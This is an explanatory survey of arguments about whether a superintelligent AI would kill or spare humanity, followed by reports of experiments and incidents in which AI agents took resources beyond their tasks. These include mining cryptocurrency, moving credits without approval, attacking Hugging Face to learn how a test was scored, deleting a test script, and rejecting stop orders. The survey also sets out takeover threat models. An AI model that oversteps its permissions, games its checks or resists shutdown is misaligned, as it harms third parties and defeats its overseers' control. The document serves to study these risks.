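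How much the human share is worth to the machine depends on which resource it is short of. According to *On Eating the Sun* (2025), an essay posted to LessWrong, the Sun is the most "nutritious" thing nearby, because the physical limit on computing speed is proportional to energy and the Sun holds most of the mass-energy within four light years. By that measure, Earth is worth three millionths of the Sun.

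Early on, though, a machine would want solid material that takes little energy to extract. Lifting all of Earth's matter out of its own gravity takes about 2.2×10^32 joules, which the Sun gives off in a week. Doing the same to Jupiter takes 170 years of the Sun's output, and about thirty times as much energy per kilogram. A machine that needed material quickly would therefore value Earth at more than its 0.2 per cent share of the planets' mass, though it might start with Mercury, which would take little more than an hour of the Sun's output.

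### Almost free is not free

Enthusiasts for rapid AI progress often argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answered them by comparing Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. Likewise, a machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose a little sunlight by leaving a hole for Earth, and would need a reason to accept that loss.

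Both inferences are sound within limits. The human share is so small that the machine would spare Earth if taking it had even a very small drawback, or if the machine cared even slightly about people. But it would need at least one of these reasons, as Bostrom had told Brown in 1999.

Yudkowsky adds that a machine that cared about people wouldn't need much solar power to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth, although to use so little, the machine would have to turn light into food far more efficiently than plants do.

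Several commenters disliked the choice of Arnault, who has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in question. One pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. Yudkowsky had already said he was making the narrower point that Arnault gives to causes he cares about, so you can't infer much from his fortune about whether he will pay for yours. Another commenter imagined the superintelligence objecting that if it gave humans an Earth, all the AI models that led to it would want one too.

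A superintelligence might also be satisfied with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for such an AI. If one escaped from OpenAI into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

### What a month is worth

Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the renamed Singularity Institute, had set out the basic case a year earlier in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argued that an indifferent AI could use both the Sun and the biosphere. Using the Sun alone would kill people, since Earth would freeze in the dark. Living things are also fuel, and burning them might speed up the AI's early projects. He recalled, without rechecking, that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it.

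That is roughly right for land. Living things contain something like 2×10^22 joules, nearly all of it on land, which is about 130 million joules per square metre. An average day's sunshine provides about 16 million. But the Sun gives off as much energy as the whole biosphere contains in less than sixty microseconds, so burning the biosphere would be worthwhile only for a machine that doesn't yet control much of the Sun's output, and would do no more than save it time.

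Soares thinks time could be valuable, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, a year's delay loses a fraction of the reachable universe equal to

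3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000,

or about one part in 5.5 billion.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, asked for this kind of estimate in the comments. He guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. Most of the gain would come from developing as fast as possible without worrying about the climate. He thought this kind of development was more likely to kill people than a shell around the Sun. He guessed that keeping Earth habitable would slow an AI down by roughly a month. By the formula above, a month's delay loses one part in 66 billion, which is within his range.

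### What people could sell

People might survive by making themselves useful to a superintelligence. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs six hours to make ten hotdogs and four hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either. If each country makes thirty hotdogs and thirty buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes thirty extra buns and trades them for fifteen of Sylvania's hotdogs, both countries end up with the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

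The example assumes that the Sylvanians stay where they are. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Freedonia could save two hours by taking Sylvania's land, it would be better off without the Sylvanians, and Ricardo's arithmetic doesn't rule this out. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which were still sent to the glue factory after cars arrived because their work no longer always paid for their hay.

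People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that people would if they could. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so a colony might work for $5 worth of sugar and could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean in return. People can't force ants to do this work. They don't buy it either, because they can't tell the ants what they want or what they would pay, whereas AI and humans will be able to talk to each other.

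Grace shows that being weak doesn't by itself make a creature useless. But ants can do things that people can't, while AI, she concedes, will probably do everything humans do at some point. People would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. She argues only that AI could become very powerful before that point.

Soares replies that a capable enough AI could rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone it wouldn't have to pay. If he is right, people would have to be worth more to the AI than anything else it could make from their matter and sunlight. Grace mentions that people could offer to get out of the way. That service is the most likely to keep its value, because it saves the AI a fight. But people would have nowhere to go if the AI wanted all the sunlight, unlike ants, which can leave the kitchen for the garden.

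### Guards and wars

Soares gives another reason for a superintelligence to kill people, similar to den Otter's. Humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks taking them apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them.

Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the discussion, argued that watching every person with several superintelligent guards would take far less than a trillionth of the available resources. Ten guards per person, using a kilowatt each, would need 8×10^13 watts, or a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. That is also about four times as much power as civilization uses now, so the guards would be a negligible burden for a machine that controlled the Sun but not for one that still relied on human power stations.

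Christiano also expects much of the danger to come early. A weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill them because it has no other way to be sure they aren't a threat. If several AIs are at war, a lead of a couple of days may decide which of them gets most of the resources, even though it hardly changes the total. He thinks such conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after AI takes over. Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

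### A trillionth of a concern

Christiano argues that if sparing people takes so few resources, the outcome depends on whether the AI has any preference about them at all, for or against. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year. People would spend far more than that to protect the environment, or to show respect to gods they don't believe in. He sees many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilization that created it, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that rules them all out.

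Yudkowsky's essay contains a partial answer. If Arnault gave away $77 at a time, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and he could spend it on far more things than that. Similarly, if an AI's minor preferences are random, they are unlikely to include humans. But Christiano doesn't expect them to be random, since the AI would have dealt with humans from the start.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He expects such an AI to build an improved version instead of keeping the originals, much as people who preserve nature might alter it to suit their own tastes. The AI might also care too little to keep people alive. One commenter described an AI that would pay a dollar for a person's survival in an economy that was turning Earth into solar collectors, where oxygen and food would cost much more than a dollar. Another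 was more worried about AIs that care about people in the wrong way, because such AIs might give people lives worse than death.

Slight concern would therefore save people only if it was concern for those who already exist, on terms they could accept. That makes survival less likely than Christiano's tiny fractions suggest at first, but it falls far short of showing that nobody would survive, and Soares didn't claim that it did. He said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity, perhaps on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer".

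### Property, and a race that nobody chose

If many AIs coexist, they might want property rules, which could protect people too. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* suggests that AIs whose goals differ from ours could use legal rights to get jobs and buy what they want within existing institutions. Barnett compares them to genetically engineered humans, who would presumably eventually surpass ordinary ones.

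*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) proposes a market rule that charges each agent for the harm it does to others. Suppose an AI wants a valley that the residents value at 15. Under one such rule, the AI gets the valley only if it values the land at more than 15, and it then pays 15. A rich enough AI could still outbid everyone for the planet, and the payment goes to whoever runs the market, not necessarily to the residents. The rule also works only if someone is strong enough to make the AI pay.

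Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, had modelled an uninhabited frontier. Colonists land at a star, grow, and launch "seeds" towards other stars, each of which belongs to whoever arrives first. On the Extropians list that March, Wei Dai asked whether colonists in the same area could enforce property rights. Hanson replied that the resources needed to catch anyone who slips ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

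Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Hanson finds that *N*/*A* = 1 at the very front of the wave, because any surplus goes into speed. If the ratio were 2, some colonists could leave earlier with half as many seeds and pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front.

The colonists could take all the matter in the galaxy without any one of them wanting all of it, because those who prefer to stay and enjoy their star fall behind. In a race like this, an AI that cared about people could lose to one that didn't, and the competition could use up the resources even if nobody designed an indifferent AI.

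Hanson's model, however, allows for large quiet regions with vast unused resources, because nearly all the colonists hurry on. Hanson told the list that a wave might already have passed through our part of space without staying long. This is less comforting if the wave starts on Earth. Two versions of the model suggest that colonists should stay at home until growth there slows, which counts against Brown's suggestion that a superintelligence would leave.

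The result also depends on a long period of uncoordinated competition. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. According to *Space races*, a later study of fast settlement, the pressure builds up over many generations of short hops and might work differently if colonists crossed long distances in only a few hops.

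### Could one machine outgrow everyone else?

The competitors Hanson describes can race one another because none is far ahead. Yudkowsky expected one machine to leave the others behind. The two men were already arguing about this in September 1998, in the messages by Finney and colleagues.

Yudkowsky had imagined computers that design faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one because the computers doing the design now run twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years, after which computing power is infinite.

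Hanson answered as an economist. Humanity had tripled in size since 1930, but computers had not begun to improve correspondingly faster. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the time to the next doubling. His objection is easier to see if each doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, so that the total is

2 / (1 − r) years.

The explosion comes after four years if *r* is 1/2, as in Yudkowsky's story, and after forty if *r* is 0.95. If *r* is 1, it never comes, and growth stays exponential. Damien Sullivan, another member, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and saw no reason for this to become explosive.

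Yudkowsky replied that the story was only an illustration. It left out nanotechnology and, above all, improvements in the quality rather than the speed of thought. He believed that with a Manhattan Project and enough computing power he could build a superhuman AI within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Nobody had yet observed a mind redesigning itself, so Hanson's figures don't refute this, but Yudkowsky also had little evidence for it beyond his confidence in his own project.

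They returned to the subject in 2008, in a long exchange that the institute published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky argued that a single project might find a few deep insights into intelligence and use them to improve its AI until it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from many small pieces of knowledge, which projects copy, buy and sell. He accepted that the world economy might one day double in weeks or months, but he expected the growth to be widely shared.

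Suppose one project controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and doubles them every 30 days, while everyone else doubles theirs every 33. The project needs about six years to reach half, which gives the others plenty of time to copy it, join forces or send inspectors. If it doubles its resources every day while the others still need 33, it reaches half in a week. So the dispute is more about how much faster the leader improves than everyone else than about how fast AI improves overall.

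### Values, costs and speed

The two sides hardly disagree about how much an AI that has already won would give up by sparing people. In his reply, Soares didn't challenge Christiano's fractions. The two sides differ about the AI's values, particularly whether it would care about people in any way that would benefit them.

The speed of the takeover affects both how well people can protect themselves and how much the AI gives up by sparing them. If many AIs advance together, a few days may be worth fighting a war over, but people also have time to trade and make rules. If one AI wins suddenly, people lose those protections, but the AI also gives up less by sparing them. Christiano noted that on views like Soares's, keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI by only hours or days.

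The two sides also differ about what people should care about. Shulman thought most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies. He argued that if death isn't nearly certain, saying it is would mislead them, as climate activists would if they claimed that missing the next target would kill everybody. Soares answered that his post was about an AI with no concern for people at all, and that most of the survival he could imagine, such as aliens buying stored copies of people's brains, would come after something he would call death. He admitted he hadn't thought much about it, because he cared mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe. Another participant first estimated a 50 per cent chance that a hostile AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered the estimate to about 20 per cent.

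Yudkowsky and Soares kept the stronger claim for the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that nobody should be allowed to build a superintelligence. The reviewer in Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* found the book well written but thought it left out a favourite argument for building one. The closest thing in the book was a question about whether humanity's death would at least be meaningful if something smarter replaced it. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that superhuman minds should eventually fill the stars, but they don't want people to rush into it and die. Moravec had hoped for such successors in 1994. Someone who shares his hope could accept all the book's predictions about the machine and still want to build it.

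## What trained AI systems have done

Developers train language models without writing a goal into them, whereas the list members who argued about superintelligence pictured a machine with a goal that somebody had written down. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, the method Hibbard had proposed, to reward answers that people approve of or that pass automatic tests. An "agent" is a model like this connected to tools, so that it can run programs, edit files or spend a budget until the job is finished.

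An agent might take computing power nobody gave it for several reasons. The extra power might help it finish its job. It might be continuing a pattern from text it has seen, including its own earlier output. The experimenter might have prompted it to, or it might have misunderstood what it was supposed to do. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted only the first of these, so an agent taking computing power doesn't necessarily confirm their prediction. Even when extra resources would help an agent, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that taking a resource may provoke responses that reduce its value.

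### Taking more than the job needs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of an isolated Linux computer and gave them maintenance jobs, such as creating an account that could only read log files. Extra powers would have been convenient for these jobs but weren't necessary. The experimenters counted gathering resources, widening access or resisting being stopped as power-seeking if it went beyond what the job required. Each model did ten jobs in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 jobs in all.

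A language model acting as judge flagged 51 of the 2,800, or 1.8 per cent, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those. The corrected rate was 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero for Grok 4 Fast, and no more than 1.6 per cent for any other model. The judge also scored resource acquisition separately, and it averaged 0.87 per cent.

Much of Gemini's figure looks like error. The models had access to the names of upcoming jobs. After finishing one, Gemini 2.5 Pro would start the next without waiting for instructions, guessing what to do from the job's name and apparently treating the job as already assigned.

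To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told the same model to acquire extra privileges, go beyond its assigned tasks and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs. The model will evidently seek power when told to, but these runs do not show what it does without such instructions.

Two of the four conditions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. If den Otter was right about survival, the threat should have increased power-seeking. The judge flagged 1.0 per cent of jobs under the threat alone and 2.0 per cent with no threat, but with so few cases the difference may be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did react to the threat. When its score was 69 per cent, it went back to repair earlier jobs and cited the threshold as its reason. This is a kind of self-preservation, but the experimenters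 had prompted it, and the model protected itself by doing more of the work they wanted.

The models were much more likely to refuse an order to stop. Partway through the task, the experimenters sent a security alert, with the correct code, telling the model to abandon it. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent. Opus treated the alert as a trick because it arrived as an ordinary user message, although the experimenters had no other way to send it. Mistaking who sent a message is different from wanting to keep going, but it would make the agent just as hard to switch off.

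These rates may be somewhat low, because the experimenters had tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator powers where that was standard practice. Each job also allowed only 25 turns, which left little time for hoarded resources to become useful.

### Does usefulness make the difference?

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to find out why models take things, even if rarely, by changing one feature of the situation at a time. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team's cloud service was about to run out of money, and the model could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a job to the graphics processors (GPUs) under somebody else's account, which had a bigger allowance. Other tasks involved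 interfering with shutdown controls or leaving hidden notes for later sessions.

Each model did every task three times in eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Most of the versions differ from the first in a single respect:

| Version | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
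| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Success described as critical | 4 |
| Success critical, with existential language added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

(The paper gives most of these results as differences in percentage points, from which the counts follow.)

The best evidence that usefulness matters comes from the two versions in which the shortcut was permitted. The agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. If they had only been imitating stories about greedy machines, its usefulness should have mattered less. Dramatic language about the stakes, which should encourage play-acting, made almost no difference.

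Blocking the official route had the largest effect. Judging by their records, most of the agents seem to have known what they were doing. In 83 of the 86 cases, a review of the records supported the view that the agent took the shortcut to get the task done. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules before breaking or going around them, though it may not have understood them.

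The models made modest use of the shortcut. In one run with the official route blocked, a model called GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after making all the permitted savings. It took 500 credits from another team and noted that finance would sort it out later. A machine that valued credits for their own sake, or wanted a reserve in case of further trouble, would have taken more. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

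Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts. In a small follow-up using the blocked route, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to four, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that instrumental incentives probably cause some of this behaviour, but they found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. The shortcut usually served the user's goal. The agent needed more money for a job someone had given it, not for a project of its own.

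### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Outside such experiments, the case that sounds most like the old prediction comes from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team was training an agent called ROME to write software when a firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on ROME, they first suspected a misconfigured system or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept recurring at times when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted GPUs to mining cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations in return for digital money, and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

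Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the story to a wider audience. The paper's account supports much less than the headline, which suggests an agent that wanted freedom and money. The team says no prompt asked for mining and the tasks didn't require it, which makes deliberate prompting unlikely. They call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning but don't identify a goal it served. Mined coins help an agent only if it can keep them and spend them on something it wants. The team doesn't provide a transcript of the agent's reasoning or report how often it mined or what happened to any coins.

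Imitation is at least as plausible an explanation. The team had trained ROME on code from about a million public repositories, and some of that code probably involved mining. An agent that tries many commands during training could repeat a familiar routine without having any use for the proceeds. It might also have run a program by mistake, without understanding everything the program did. Whatever the explanation, the agent used expensive hardware for something nobody had asked for, and the team learned of it from a firewall.

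### A break-in to learn how a test was marked

The motive is clearer in a much larger incident from July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Decoder at first reported that they had broken in to steal the solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The testers had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks, and the agents were looking for another way to get a passing score.

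Neither motive requires hostility towards Hugging Face. The agents were looking for information and treated another company's computers as a possible way to get it. Many identified the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. This was acquisition as a means to a goal, although the goal was only to pass a test. It came closer to the indifference Yudkowsky and Bostrom described than anything ROME is known to have done.

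The agents resembled Bostrom's machine that keeps counting its million paperclips, in that they went to great lengths to remove a doubt about whether they had succeeded. They already had answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they had got them. METR inferred this motive from the agents' messages and written reasoning. There was so much text that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the details could change.

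### Runaway numbers

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models would start to behave like paperclip maximizers when their instructions called for moderation. It used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each task ten times for 100 steps.

The models mostly succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target. When they had to keep two quantities near 100 each, they often did so for a while and then let one grow far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity within a few units of 100 but ended with the second almost 11,000 above its target.

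Pihlakas and Kuriakose also asked the models to build up two quantities with diminishing returns, so balancing them worked better than accumulating just one. Claude began sensibly, but from the eleventh step through the hundredth it put all ten available units into the first quantity each time. It finished with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second. An explicit hint about balance helped, but the failures still occurred.

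The paper describes these failures as systematically similar to those of a runaway optimiser. It suggests several possible causes but doesn't claim to have established any. One is that training has taught models to treat more reward as always better, and another is that developers train models on a simple sum of several scores. Suppose a model has ten units to divide between two goods. If its score is the sum of the two amounts, five of each scores 10, and so does ten of one and none of the other. If its score is the sum of their square roots, the even split scores about 4.5 and the lopsided one only about 3.2. A model that had learned the first kind of scoring would rate both splits equally, even though one neglects a good entirely.

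A third explanation is that the models copy their own previous answers. They can see those answers, and a system trained to continue text may continue the pattern and lose track of the task. The detailed records fit this explanation well. In the run that ended almost 11,000 too high, the model's requests went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and, with a few interruptions, kept rising to 325. A system maximizing the quantity would presumably have requested 325 from the start. In another run, with the quantity already more than 200 above its target, the model's requests went 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. A maximizer has no reason to count down, and a model still tracking the target would have requested nothing.

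So in at least some of the runs that look most like a paperclip maximizer, the language model is probably continuing a sequence of numbers. It could still do harm if it were in charge of a water supply. But a machine stuck in a pattern doesn't plan around obstacles, and the argument from indifference depends on a machine that does.

### Will more training make them maximizers?

There is a good case that language models are not maximizers. They usually do what someone asks and stop. Even when the official route was blocked and a shortcut would have worked, the agents did not take it in 173 of 210 runs. Some give up easily. Grok 4 Fast, which had the cleanest record in the *SysAdmin* tests, tended to abandon a hard job after four or five turns. A paperclip maximizer would keep trying, and it wouldn't change its plans because of a reminder about company policy.

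Their training may explain this. A model trained on human writing learns how people do a job, which includes asking permission and knowing when to stop. Later training rewards particular answers, but Turner came to think that a system can pick up habits from rewards without caring about reward itself.

The reply is that developers increasingly train models on outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, and this favours whatever gets results. Suppose an agent takes forbidden resources in a fraction p of its attempts. It succeeds with probability s when it takes them and t when it doesn't. If each round of training makes each kind of behaviour more common in proportion to its success, then after n rounds the odds that the agent takes the resources are

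[p / (1 − p)] × (s / t)^n.

If p is 1 per cent, s is 0.9 and t is 0.45, the odds that the agent takes the resources double every round, even if nobody intends this or notices it. The agent takes them more than half the time after seven rounds, and about 91 per cent of the time after ten.

By the same formula, developers can prevent this if they catch and refuse to reward enough of the thefts. If they catch 60 per cent, s falls to 0.36, which is less than t, and the habit dies out. But an agent that hides its thefts would escape the correction. In the ROME case, if mining didn't help the agent pass its tests, the formula gives no reason to think that training on those tests made it mine more.

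The *SysAdmin* results give the reply some support. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini cheated on tests in roughly 8 or 9 per cent of jobs, far more often than they sought power, and GPT-5.2 once deleted a test script after struggling with a job for 15 turns. Azarm and colleagues think such cheating takes ability, pressure to succeed and an unwillingness to accept failure. Customers want agents with both ability and persistence, so developers have good commercial reasons to supply them. Grok 4 Fast had a clean record, but its completion rate never exceeded 43 per cent, against 75 per cent for GPT-5.2 at its best.

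GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were both capable models, but neither took a shortcut in the *Instrumental Choices* tests. Greater ability evidently doesn't have to bring more of this behaviour, at least in short tasks with clear rules. However, 168 runs without a shortcut are compatible with a true rate of almost 2 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, an agent that did a hundred independent jobs would have a 63 per cent chance of taking a shortcut at least once.

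The best test of outcome training's effect would compare models that differ only in how much of it they have had. Yufei He and colleagues ask, in the subtitle of their 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class the paper's benchmark as a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do, so a high score wouldn't by itself show that a model is inclined to pursue such goals. Neither of the two 2026 benchmarks isolates the effect of outcome training, because the models they compare come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

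If outcome training does make agents take more, it might only strengthen their habit of taking what the current job needs. To resemble the superintelligence in the mailing-list argument, an agent would also have to keep seeking resources after the job was over. Azarm and colleagues recommend tests that last for days or weeks, long enough for resources taken during one job to become useful in another.
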